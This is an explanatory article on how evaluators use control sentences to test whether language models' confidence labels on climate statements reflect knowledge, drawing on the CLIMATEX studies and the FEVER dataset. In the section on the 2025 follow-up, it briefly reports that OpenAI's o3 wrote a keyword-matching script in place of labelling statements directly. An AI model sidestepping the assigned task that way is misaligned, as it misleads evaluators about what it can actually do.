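# Control sets of true, false, meaningless and satirical sentences in language model evaluation

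## Why evaluators add sentences from outside the subject being tested

Researchers often test a language model by having it judge statements, for example as true or false, or as well or poorly supported. A control set is a group of sentences from outside the subject being tested. Evaluators ask the model nearly the same question about these sentences as they ask about the subject itself, and use the replies to find out what the model's answers depend on.

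Suppose a model has to estimate how confident experts are in each of 100 statements from climate change reports, and it answers "high" to 80 of them. The model may have learned a good deal of climate science in training, and experts may be confident about most of what they publish. Or the model might answer "high" to almost any sentence, including a false one such as "Lisbon is the capital of Norway" or a meaningless one such as "The spoon admires the number nine." We can't tell which explanation is right from the 80 answers alone. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) faced this problem in *CLIMATEX*, which tests models on real climate statements, so they added general facts, general falsehoods, nonsense and satirical news as a check.

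### What a score leaves open

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model, and a test item as one question or problem in that set. Here each item is a statement, and the task is to choose a label for it. The evaluator sends the model a prompt containing an instruction, the permitted labels and the statement. In the climate case, the labels are "low", "medium", "high" and "very high", which the evaluator scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. The prompt also allows the reply "I don't know". The statements about the subject being tested form the domain set. The evaluator compares each reply with the experts' label and counts the matches.

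That count can mislead. If the experts labelled 5 of the 100 statements "low", 30 "medium", 50 "high" and 15 "very high", a model that always answers "high" gets 50 right. A model that has learned some of the science, and makes mistakes across all four labels, may also get 50 right. Choosing at random would give about 25, so both models beat chance by the same margin, although only the second has learned any climate science.

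Breaking the result down by label exposes a model that always answers "high", because it gets every "high" statement right and every other statement wrong. The breakdown does not reveal subtler habits. For example, a model that reacts to cautious wording will spread its answers over several labels and get some right under each.

This is a problem of construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define in *Measuring what Matters* as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the evaluator wants to measure. They reviewed 445 published benchmarks (standard sets of test items for language models) and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, while 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of their recommendations is to measure only the phenomenon of interest, which includes controlling for unrelated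 tasks that may affect the result. Choosing from a fixed list of four words is one such task, since a model can be good or bad at it regardless of what it knows about the climate.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, for example by treating a good score on a mathematics benchmark as a general ability to reason mathematically. In January 2026, the United States standards agency, NIST, published draft guidance on automated evaluations. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

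### Habits that can pass for knowledge

A response pattern is a habit of answering that does not depend on whether the sentence is true. The simplest is to give every sentence the same label. A model with this habit would answer "high" for sentences about retreating glaciers, the price of copper in 1990 and Lisbon as the capital of Norway. Label bias is a built-in preference for some labels, which *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to properties of the label words, including their length. *Beyond Performance* (2024) reports substantial label bias in ten models across 279 classification tasks, including in larger models and models trained to follow instructions. Those models had between 7 and 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, so the finding shows that the habit exists but is weak evidence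 of how common it is in today's leading systems.

A model may also assign confidence labels at random. Three statements that experts hold with equal confidence, on sea level, rainfall and soil moisture, might get "low", "very high" and "medium" for reasons unrelated to their content. Asking the same question twice may not reveal this, because a model set to give its most probable answer will repeat an arbitrary label each time. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) said they included nonsense and satire because they were concerned about random labelling.

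Agreement bias is a tendency to accept a statement regardless of its content. A model with this bias answers "yes" when asked whether the Danube flows into the Black Sea and also when asked whether it flows into the Baltic. In a confidence task, it would give high labels to whatever the prompt asserts. The idea comes from survey research, where people show this tendency. Models trained on human writing may show it too, though this is an assumption.

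Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption on five models, using nine tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. He compared a neutral choice between two options ("Valid" or "Void") with yes-or-no questions. In English the models leaned towards "no", and all but one still did when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The result may not carry over to climate statements, because the material was all legal and each condition had only one wording, but it does mean that evaluators cannot assume which answer a model will favour.

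Reliance on surface cues is harder to spot. A surface cue is a feature of the wording that lets a model predict the right label without knowing the facts. For example, a model might answer "medium" whenever a sentence contains "may" or "could", and "high" whenever it contains a percentage. If climate reports contain more hedging where the evidence is thin, this model will score fairly well.

The standard warning is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to solve arithmetic problems. Its owner was unconsciously giving it cues to the right answer, as *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recounts. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) applies the lesson to language models, using simple features that predict benchmark answers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes more generally that high accuracy does not establish competence unless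 the researcher has controlled for shallow shortcuts.

Evaluators need cases in which the right behaviour is already clear, because a model's answers can change consistently with some feature of a sentence that has nothing to do with its truth. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) illustrates the problem with a signalling game, in which seven models had to describe a hidden pair of objects by choosing one option from a fixed menu. Huynh scored the choices under three rules. In all 21 combinations of model and rule, the choices depended reliably on the objects. Yet in 8 of the 21, on the measure the game was built to provide, the models were statistically indistinguishable from a player choosing at random. The paper is a single-author preprint and the game is very different from labelling statements, but the logical point still applies.

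### Positive and negative controls

Laboratory scientists have long built control cases into their experiments. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from growing biofilm, a protective layer that can make them more resistant to antibiotics. Each plate has many small wells. Some receive a compound under test, some receive an antibiotic known to prevent all biofilm, and some receive nothing. If biofilm grows despite the antibiotic, or fails to grow in the untreated wells, something is wrong with the set-up, and the results for the new compounds may be unreliable.

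The antibiotic is the positive control, where an effect should appear, and the untreated well is the negative control, where it should not. *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series*, a paper on vaccine safety research, explains that "positive" and "negative" refer to the presence or absence of an association. They don't describe whether a result is good or bad. Because usage varies between fields, Hunter and colleagues prefer "non-null" and "null".

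Controls can come from well outside the subject of a study. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* examined the health of people who caught the virus after vaccination. Its positive control was fatigue in unvaccinated people after infection, a known effect that a sound method should reproduce. Its negative controls included ingrown toenails and hearing aid fittings. Nobody expected the infection to cause either, so a difference between the groups would have pointed to a fault in the comparison.

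Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, give two conditions from epidemiology for a useful control. It must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome of interest, and it must be open to the same biases as the main comparison, so irrelevance alone is not enough. Applied to language models, the second condition explains why evaluators keep the labels the same and the prompt nearly the same. If the control sentences came with a different question, a model's habit of answering "high" might disappear, and the check would miss it. Bots and colleagues also advise researchers to specify beforehand what they will count as a null result.

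Without a negative control, a method can keep confirming things that do not exist. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, studied tests linguists use to find out which grammatical constructions a model has learned. The models treated some groups of sentences as distinct constructions that human speakers do not recognise. When Dunn and Eida simulated a linguist who wrongly believed in these constructions, the tests supported the false belief with high accuracy.

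### The four types of sentence

A control set for a labelling task combines both kinds of control. It contains four types of sentence. Before the test, the evaluator fixes the expected response for each type, which is the answer a knowledgeable and careful model should give. The expected responses below follow the scheme of Lacombe and colleagues, but the examples are invented.

| Type | What it is | Example | Expected response |
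|---|---|---|---|
| True | A true sentence states a general fact that anyone can check. | The Danube flows into the Black Sea. | "High" or "very high" |
| False | A false sentence makes a general claim that anyone can show to be wrong. | Lisbon is the capital of Norway. | "Low" |
| Meaningless | A meaningless sentence is grammatical but makes no sense, or gives nobody any means of checking it. | A spoon admired the number nine. | "Low" or no label |
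| Satirical | A satirical sentence imitates a news report for comic effect, usually with invented events. | Local man enters fourth year of looking for his other glove. | "Low" or no label, unless the content happens to be true |

True and false sentences together serve as the positive control. They concern simple facts that are not in dispute, so a method that can detect knowledge at all should show a clear difference between the labels for the two groups. Evaluators need both groups because a model that always answers "high" or always answers "low" would look excellent on one of them.

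Meaningless sentences are the negative control. They offer no fact to recall, so a confident label such as "high" or "very high" must come from something other than knowledge. Earlier research on text classification used a similar idea. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) describes a procedure that joins random words from the test material into a string as long as an average text, then records the probability the model assigns to each label. Because the string means almost nothing, these probabilities show the model's existing bias toward particular labels. The researcher can average them over many strings and use the result to correct the real predictions.

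In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed whole classes of words from the sentence pairs in a language-understanding test, which often left nonsense. If a model still gave the "right" answers, the test probably contained surface cues. In more recent work on how models represent truth, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses sentences about invented places, such as a city called Staakess. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also builds statements from made-up names, so that the model has no real fact to recover.

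Satire fits the laboratory scheme less well. A satirical sentence has a clear meaning and the confident tone of reporting, but its author does not intend anyone to believe it. It tests whether the model takes the literal content at face value. A model would give the sentence a high label if it reacted to the style of a news report or accepted whatever the prompt asserts.

The control sentences could in principle all come from climate science, including the false claims and satire, but using other subjects makes a model's errors easier to interpret. Judging how strongly the evidence supports a statement about, say, future rainfall takes a specialist, while checking where Lisbon is does not, and a model that gets the rainfall statement wrong may simply not know the answer. A general habit of answering "high" should appear as readily with rivers and capital cities as with glaciers, and evaluators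 can recognise it there without first establishing what the model knows about the climate.

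## The climate-confidence studies that used all four types

Lacombe and colleagues used all four types of control sentence in 2023 and again in a follow-up two years later. Both studies mainly tested how well language models can estimate the confidence of climate experts. The 2023 figures are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested, but they still show in detail how control sentences can change the way we read a score.

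### Climate statements with expert labels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Its sixth assessment includes three reports on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. The scientists who write them attach a confidence level to many findings. Under guidelines from 2010, the level depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how much experts agree.

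For example, the physical science report assigns high confidence to the statement that marine heatwaves have roughly doubled in frequency since the 1980s. It assigns medium confidence to the statement that the late-summer area of Arctic sea ice was smaller than at any time in at least 1,000 years. It assigns low confidence to its projections of sea level over the next 2,000 years, including a rise of about 2 to 3 metres if warming stops at 1.5°C. A "low" label on an IPCC statement means that the evidence is thin or that experts disagree, not that the statement is false.

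Lacombe and colleagues built the CLIMATEX dataset by extracting the text of all three reports and keeping every complete sentence that ended with a confidence level in brackets. This gave them 8,094 statements. The IPCC scale has a fifth level, "very low", but the final reports contain almost no statements at that level, so the dataset has four labels.

The researchers set aside 300 statements for testing, of which the experts had labelled 50 "low", 100 "medium", 100 "high" and 50 "very high". They then edited these statements by hand. According to an early description of the dataset, *IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements*, they added context to 23 sentences, split 19 that had conflicting labels and replaced 5 that made no sense outside their paragraph. They also deleted opening words such as "However" and "In summary" from 29 sentences, because these might bias a model's choice. They kept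 other possible cues, such as the phrase "very likely".

### How the models did on the climate statements

In June 2023 the researchers tested three commercial models: GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Command-XL from Cohere. They ran the labelling test in two ways. In the zero-shot setting, the model received only the instructions and the statement. In the few-shot setting, it also received four statements with their correct labels, one for each level.

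Besides accuracy, the researchers used the 0-to-3 scores to calculate bias and slope. The bias is the model's average score minus the experts' average, so a bias of +1 means the model's labels are one level too high on average. The slope is how much the model's average score rises from one expert label to the next. A perfect model has a slope of 1, and a model that gives every statement the same label has a slope of 0.

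| Model | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, few-shot | Slope, zero-shot | Bias, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.4% | 41.7% | 0.215 | −0.046 |
| GPT-4 | 44.3% | 47.0% | 0.223 | +0.042 |
| Command-XL | 31.0% | 32.0% | 0.069 | +0.708 |

GPT-4 scored highest, at 47.0%. Three college-educated volunteers who were not scientists scored 36.2%, though a group that small gives only a rough comparison. Command-XL scored below the 33.3% that a model would get by always answering "high", which matches the experts on 100 of the 300 statements. It was also strongly over-confident, meaning here that it overestimated the experts' confidence, not that it was too sure of its own replies.

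The published precision and recall figures are enough to calculate how often each model chose each label. In the zero-shot setting, Command-XL answered "high" 229 times and "very high" 68 times, and gave the other 3 statements a lower label. GPT-4 divided most of its answers between "medium" (139) and "high" (144). It chose "low" only 3 times, although the experts had given that label to 50 statements.

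Responses to the climate statements alone cannot explain these counts. Command-XL may have lacked the climate knowledge to separate strong findings from weak ones, or it may have given high labels to any statement. GPT-4 may have avoided "low" because it assessed the climate statements as well supported, or because it rarely used that label for anything.

### The 337 control sentences

Lacombe and colleagues describe their control set, which they call a baseline dataset, in an appendix. They wanted to check that their method could detect differences between models and between kinds of material, and to compare their main results with results from outside climate science. They kept the prompt as close as possible to the original but removed its references to climate science and the IPCC.

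The 337 sentences came from three existing collections. The true and false claims came from FEVER, an automated fact-checking dataset. The meaningless sentences came from ReCOGS, a dataset for research on how models interpret sentences. The satire came from The Onion, an American satirical news publication.

| Type | Source | Number of sentences | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | FEVER | 100 | "High" (2) or "very high" (3) |
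| False | FEVER | 100 | "Low" (0) |
| Meaningless | ReCOGS | 100 | No label, or "low" (0) |
| Satirical | The Onion | 37 | No label, or "low" (0), but possibly "high" or "very high" for a sentence that is true |

The researchers had no expert confidence labels for these sentences, so they inferred the expected responses from what they knew about each source. This works well for FEVER, whose claims come with a verdict. It works less well for The Onion, because the researchers say that some of the 37 sentences may be true but don't identify them. Nobody can score a model's "high" answer to one of these sentences as right or wrong without checking that sentence.

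The scheme also uses "low" in two senses. For an IPCC statement, the label means weak evidence or disagreement, but for a claim such as "Lisbon is the capital of Norway", it means overwhelming evidence against the claim. The control question is how confident humans are in the statement, so "low" is the natural answer for a false one. But a model could also take "confidence" to mean how settled the matter is, so a "very high" label on a sentence that everybody knows to be false may reflect a misreading of the question.

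The researchers present the expected responses together with the results and do not state when they chose them. The timing matters little for the true and false claims, where the right answers are obvious, but it matters more for the meaningless sentences, because accepting both "low" and no label makes the test easier to pass.

### Results on the control set

A no-answer response is "I don't know" or any other reply that contains none of the four labels. The true-false gap is a model's average score on true sentences minus its average score on false ones. The gaps below are calculated from the averages that Lacombe and colleagues report.

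| Model | No-answer rate on meaningless sentences | Average on false claims | Average on true claims | True-false gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 57% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Command-XL | 0% | Over-confident | Over-confident | Not stated |

The researchers describe Command-XL as very over-confident on every source. They show its averages in a chart but don't give the numbers in the text. The description makes sense for the false, meaningless and satirical sentences, but it is harder to apply to the true claims, where "very high" was an acceptable answer.

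Command-XL gave high labels to all the false general claims and nonsense in the control set, which a lack of climate knowledge alone would not explain. Its bias of +0.708 on the climate statements therefore probably reflects a general tendency to give high labels. Someone who saw only the climate results might have concluded that Command-XL overestimated the certainty of climate science.

The control set also helps explain GPT-4's tendency to avoid "low" on the climate statements. GPT-4 averaged 0.3 on the false claims. Any label other than "low" adds at least 1 to the total score, so it gave "low" to roughly two-thirds or more of the false claims that it labelled. Since GPT-4 could use the label, its avoidance of "low" on the climate statements must have another cause. For example, the mention of the IPCC in the climate prompt may have led the model to treat the statements as well-supported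 findings.

Neither GPT model fully matched the expected responses. A model that always rated true claims "high" or "very high" would average at least 2 on them. Both models averaged less, so they must have rated some true claims "medium" or "low". A model that answered exactly as expected would also have a true-false gap of at least 2. GPT-4 came closer to this than GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly because it rated false claims lower.

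Different sets of answers can produce the same average. GPT-4 could have averaged 0.3 on false claims by answering "low" to 70 and "medium" to 30, or by answering "low" to 90 and "very high" to 10. The second would be a more serious failure. A count of each label for each type of sentence would distinguish these cases.

The no-answer rates alone cannot show which model handled the meaningless sentences better, because the researchers accept both no answer and "low" as responses to nonsense. GPT-3.5-turbo declined to label 57% of the 100 meaningless sentences and GPT-4 declined 25%. The margins of error are about 10 and 8 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But if GPT-4 answered "low" to the other 75 sentences, all of its responses were acceptable.

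Both models answered "I don't know" far more often for nonsense than for climate statements, though the instructions allowed that answer in both tests. In the zero-shot setting, GPT-3.5-turbo gave no usable label for 5 of the 300 climate statements, and GPT-4 labelled all 300. The change of prompt may explain part of this difference, but a model that always gave a label, or declined at random, would be unlikely to produce it.

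The evidence from satire is weaker. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the two GPT models generally handled true, false and satirical sentences appropriately, but they show the averages for satire only in the chart. With 37 sentences, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points. The unidentified true sentences add to the uncertainty, so the satire results can support the other results but are not enough to establish a conclusion by themselves.

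### From the results to a claim about knowledge

Lacombe and colleagues use the control set to argue that their results are unlikely to be random, because the models performed consistently on climate and general sentences. They add that the classifications are probably based on "true model 'knowledge'" of facts and confidence levels seen in training.

There is good evidence that the two GPT models did not choose labels at random. A model that did would give true and false claims about the same average score, but GPT-4's averages differed by 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3.

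The claim about knowledge also assumes that the models judged climate statements in the same way as general facts, which the control set does not test. GPT-4 could know many facts about cities and films and still label climate statements by their cautious wording. The tasks also require different knowledge. Someone can recognise a false claim by knowing the relevant fact, but estimating expert confidence in a climate finding requires some knowledge of the evidence behind it. The results fit this distinction, since GPT-4 separated true from false claims fairly well but matched the climate experts less than half the time.

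The researchers were more careful in the main part of the 2023 paper, where they write that they cannot tell whether the models had developed a real ability or were recalling text from their training data, which the companies had not disclosed. They lean towards recall, because the models did better on the report published before GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended. They also list the effect of wording as a question for future work. *IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements* calls the models' answers on the non-climate sentences "intuitive", but also warns that the models may be picking up linguistic cues in the climate statements.

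### The 2025 follow-up

In 2025, Lacombe and colleagues repeated the climate test on a wider range of models. They mainly wanted to find out whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, estimate expert confidence better when they reason for longer.

Without web search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7%, the highest of the models that the researchers only prompted. After two years of development, this was only a small gain over the 47.0% that GPT-4 achieved with examples in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model in the same family, scored 45.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 40.7%, but it used a keyword-matching script that it wrote instead of labelling the statements directly. Among models that do not reason at length, GPT-4o scored 44.0% and GPT-4 scored 42.4%. RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on CLIMATEX statements from outside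 the test set, beat all of these scores with 53.7%.

When the researchers let Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web, its score rose to 89.3%. They take this as a sign that models lack access to the right evidence more than reasoning ability. But the reports are online, with the confidence levels printed beside the statements, so a search may return the answer itself. The scores without search are a better guide to what a model has learned.

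More reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning and 45.0% with an allowance of 64 to 192 tokens (short pieces of text), but it fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The confidence labels it gave were too high on average, by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens.

Control sentences could help explain that rise. If longer reasoning also raised the labels for false and meaningless sentences, the model would be giving higher labels in general. If those labels stayed low, the cause would more probably be how the model reasoned about climate statements. Lacombe and colleagues do not report control results for different amounts of reasoning.

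The 2025 study also reports Cohen's kappa, a statistic that adjusts accuracy for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels that match the experts' labels, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The researchers set pₑ at 25%, the expected score of a model that picks among four labels at random. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives (0.487 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.316.

This adjustment removes the credit a model would get for guessing at random, but it leaves some credit for always giving the same answer. A model that always answered "high" would match 33.3% of the test statements and receive a kappa of about 0.11. Gemma Instruct 7B, a small Google model, scored almost exactly that, with an accuracy of 33.4% and a kappa of 0.112. Cohen's kappa normally accounts for how often each label appears in both sets of answers, which gives a constant answer a score of zero. The weakest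 models may therefore have followed a simple response pattern in the climate tests, so separate control results for each model would be especially valuable.

### What the follow-up reports about its controls

The 2025 study uses the same three sources, FEVER, ReCOGS and The Onion, but does not provide those separate results. Lacombe and colleagues report that models replied "I don't know" at "relatively high rates" to the satirical and meaningless sentences, and gave higher average labels to true claims than to false ones. They do not give the rates, the averages, the number of sentences or the names of the models concerned.

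Without these details, readers cannot tell whether every model passed. In 2023, Command-XL's failure showed up in the figures for individual models. A general statement that models often declined to answer could be true of most systems even if one or two labelled every piece of nonsense "high". The size of the true-false gap also matters, because gaps of 0.1 and 2 would both fit the published description.

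The researchers also repeated the climate test with a setting that lets a model vary its replies, and most labels stayed the same. Changing the wording of the prompt had little effect on the results. These checks make it less likely that the labels depended on chance or on one phrasing. They cannot replace the control sentences, because a model that always answered "high" would pass both checks.

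The study also included 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of evidence that they cause cancer. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 66.9% of these classifications without reasoning and 62.4% once it began to reason. The researchers treat the results as evidence that their findings extend beyond climate science. The cancer data are a second domain set because correct answers again require specialist knowledge, and a good score again doesn't show how the model achieved it.

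Lacombe and colleagues conclude from the satirical and meaningless sentences that the climate labels are "not simply random predictions". This is a much more modest claim than their 2023 conclusion, which attributed the models' answers to knowledge acquired in training. The later claim only rules out random labelling, and it requires no assumption about how the models judge climate statements.

The conclusion that the model is not labelling at random is therefore the safer of the two, although the published evidence for it is less detailed. It still leaves open the possibility that the model always answers "high" or bases its answers on the hedges in a sentence, since neither is random labelling.

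### Later work on expert confidence

*LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025), from Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory, used CLIMATEX to test how four OpenAI models handle expert confidence in climate statements. The best result was 51.33%, and the newest model, GPT-4.5-preview, outperformed earlier versions. The published summary reports no results on control sentences.

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) takes its statements from the United States' National Climate Assessment, which uses the same four confidence labels. Of the 770 claims in its dataset, 415 are labelled "high" and 13 "low". A model that always answered "high" would score 53.9% on a labelling test made from these claims, slightly more than any model in the studies above scored on CLIMATEX without search. Collections of expert findings may often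 be skewed towards high confidence, because experts tend to publish what they are fairly sure of.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites the 2025 follow-up as evidence that longer reasoning makes models more over-confident, alongside research on how sure models are of their own answers. The climate test, however, measures a model's estimate of how sure the experts are.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published results from running the 337-sentence control set on a model released this year. Current models would probably separate the true and false claims more clearly than GPT-4 did in 2023. How they would respond to meaningless sentences is harder to predict, because GPT-4 declined to label them less than half as often as GPT-3.5-turbo did, although GPT-4 was the stronger model.

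## True and false sentences from fact-checking collections

Lacombe and colleagues took the 200 true and false claims in their control set from FEVER, a large collection that researchers use to train and test automated fact-checking systems. How much the difference between a model's results on true and false claims reveals about its knowledge depends on how people wrote the claims, what the labels mean and whether the claims appeared in the model's training data.

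### From Wikipedia sentences to labelled claims

FEVER contains 185,445 short claims, which 50 annotators wrote and labelled in two stages. To build it, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) sampled sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia.

In the first stage, an annotator received one sentence and wrote single-fact claims about the subject of the page it came from. For example, a sentence listing India's neighbours led to "India borders 6 countries." The annotator then altered each claim in up to six ways: rephrasing it, negating it, swapping in something similar, swapping in something of a different kind, making it more specific and making it more general. In the guidelines' examples, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes "Obama has never been to the UK before" by negation and "Barack Obama visited France" by substitution.

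An altered claim can still be true, like the one about France, so the claims needed separate labels. In the second stage, annotators judged each claim against Wikipedia. They knew which page it was about but not which sentence it came from. They chose "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and for the first two they recorded the sentences that justified the choice. They were told in the guidelines to use common sense but not their own knowledge of the world, and were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim.

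All three claims below come from FEVER. The first two appear with their evidence in Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020), *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*.

| Label | Claim | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Claire Danes is wedded to an actor from England. | One page says she is married to Hugh Dancy, and another says he is an English actor. |
| Refuted | Rogue appears in Canadian comic books. | Rogue's page describes a superhero in American comic books. |
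| Not enough information | Ares is a Senator. | The annotators found nothing that settled it either way. |

The third label covers many claims that an informed reader would call false. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to use it for "Shakira is Canadian", even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Claims with this label are therefore poor examples of sentences that nobody could verify, and Lacombe and colleagues left them out.

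To check consistency, Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 of the claims. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators. Here pₒ is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label, averaged over the claims, and pₑ is the share that would match if annotators chose at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

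Fleiss' kappa for the annotators' labels on 7,506 FEVER claims was 0.6841. About 50% of all FEVER claims are labeled "supported", 23% "refuted" and 26% "not enough information", so two annotators would agree about 38% of the time by chance (pₑ ≈ 0.38). If the 7,506 claims had the same mix, two annotators agreed about 80% of the time.

The kappa probably understates how reliable the supported and refuted claims are. Annotators disagreed in one of every five pairs, but many of these disagreements were probably about whether Wikipedia held enough evidence, which depends on how long someone looks. Expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of the claims, with no suggested time limit, and the regular annotators had found only 72% of the evidence that the experts found.

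### Why evaluators borrow the claims

FEVER claims suit a control set because they are short and self-contained. They average 9.4 words, counting punctuation marks, and each must name its subject instead of using "he" or "it". They cover films, people, places, companies and other subjects, so a model's strength or weakness in one field should not dominate the result. An evaluator can draw 100 supported and 100 refuted claims at random without writing or checking any of them.

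Many other collections are harder to use this way. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) asked eight experts to read samples from 29 sets of claims and decide whether each claim contained enough information to be judged. For instance, a reader can't judge "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. All eight found that they could not judge at least half of the claims they read without a web search. FEVER was one of the few collections in which at least three-quarters of the claims were clear enough to judge with a search.

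Climate statements are often long and cautiously phrased, while FEVER claims are short and contain almost no hedges, since the guidelines banned wording such as "might be" and "it is reported that". If a model infers confidence from hedges, this habit could distort its climate labels without affecting its results on the FEVER control. An evaluator who suspects the habit could add true and false general claims with hedges, such as "The Danube may flow into the Black Sea."

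### Where the expected responses are too simple

For most of FEVER, it is reasonable to expect "high" or "very high" for supported claims and "low" for refuted ones, but the labels record what Wikipedia said in 2017, which may not be true. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" for this reason. They also told claim writers not to check whether the original sentence was accurate. When they later examined the errors of an early fact-checking system, they found that one Wikipedia page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st largest in the world and another ranked it 42nd.

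Some facts have changed since 2017. One example claim in the guidelines says that India shares a border with the world's most populous country, which was then China. India has since overtaken China, so a model that answers "low" today is right, although the 2017 evidence supports the claim. The annotators also ignored tense in most cases, so they could mark "Neil Armstrong is an astronaut" as supported although Armstrong died in 2012. A model that takes the present tense literally might rate it lower.

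A few refutations are also weak. Rogue's appearance in American comic books does not rule out that a Canadian publisher also printed her, and the same reasoning would have led to "not enough information" in the Shakira case. The guidelines list "Water occurs artificially" as refuted on the evidence that water "also occurs in nature", but a chemist would not label the claim false.

The expected response for true claims has a different problem, because FEVER's labels do not record how well known a fact is. "Canada is in North America", another example from the guidelines, surely deserves "very high". Accepting "high" as well lets a model pass while rating an undisputed fact no higher than a well-supported research finding. But a lower rating may be reasonable for a lesser-known claim in the guidelines, that Carlos Retegui coached Argentina's men's field hockey team in 2004.

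GPT-4's average of 1.9 on the true claims is slightly low. The model may have been too cautious about obvious facts, or it may have rated those correctly and given "medium" or "low" to obscure ones. Only the first would be a fault in how it uses the labels. An evaluator could distinguish the two cases by sorting the claims into well-known and obscure facts before the test and requiring "very high" only for the well-known ones.

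### Words that give the label away

People asked to write false sentences tend to reuse the same few words. Thorne and colleagues noticed early on that most annotators struggled to negate a claim without just adding "not", so they changed the writing interface to highlight and discourage such claims.

The change did not remove the pattern. *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation* (Schulte, Binau and Derczynski, 2020) used samples with equal numbers of each label to measure how often individual words occurred with each one. A word unrelated to the label would occur with each label about a third of the time. Of the claims containing "not", 86% were labelled "refuted". Of those containing "only", 90% had the same label, apparently also "refuted". Each word appeared in about 4% of claims.

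The words "not" and "only" could distort a control set. In a typical sample of 100 refuted claims, about 21 would contain at least one of them, compared with at most 3 in 100 supported claims. A model with no factual knowledge that answered "low" whenever a claim contained either word and "high" otherwise would average about 1.6 on the false claims and at least 1.9 on the true ones, a gap of about 0.4.

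That gap is large enough to be mistaken for slight knowledge, but it is much smaller than the gaps of 1.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.6 for GPT-4, so these two words cannot explain the 2023 results. A gap of 0.3 or 0.4 on FEVER claims, however, should not count as a pass.

Schulte and colleagues also list "incapable" among the words that most strongly separate refuted claims from supported ones. The word is oddly frequent for claims about general facts, and annotators may have used it because the annotation screen discouraged "not". One FEVER claim, for example, is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country.

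Schulte and colleagues conclude that FEVER is "somewhat free" of such patterns, since the strongest cues appear in few claims. They acknowledge that this seems to conflict with earlier work by Tal Schuster and colleagues, who in 2019 predicted FEVER labels from the claims alone. The two results are compatible, because a classifier trained on thousands of labelled claims can combine many weak cues.

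The claim-only result means something different for a control set than for a fact-checking test. A fact-checking system is supposed to use the evidence, so any success without it suggests a shortcut. A model tested on the control set receives no evidence, and we want it to recognise false claims from facts it learned in training. A classifier built on a pretrained language model may also use facts learned in pretraining, so its success could come partly from those facts and partly from cues in the claims.

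A classifier that only counts words gives a cleaner test because it can learn only which words go with which label. Thibault and colleagues trained one on the 40 most frequent words in each of their collections, and FEVER passed. But they first removed stop words, very common words that many text-analysis programs discard. Standard stop-word lists usually include "not", so the check may have missed FEVER's best-known cue. An evaluator could repeat the check with stop words left in, train the classifier on FEVER claims outside the control set, and replace the control claims if it separates true from false well above chance.

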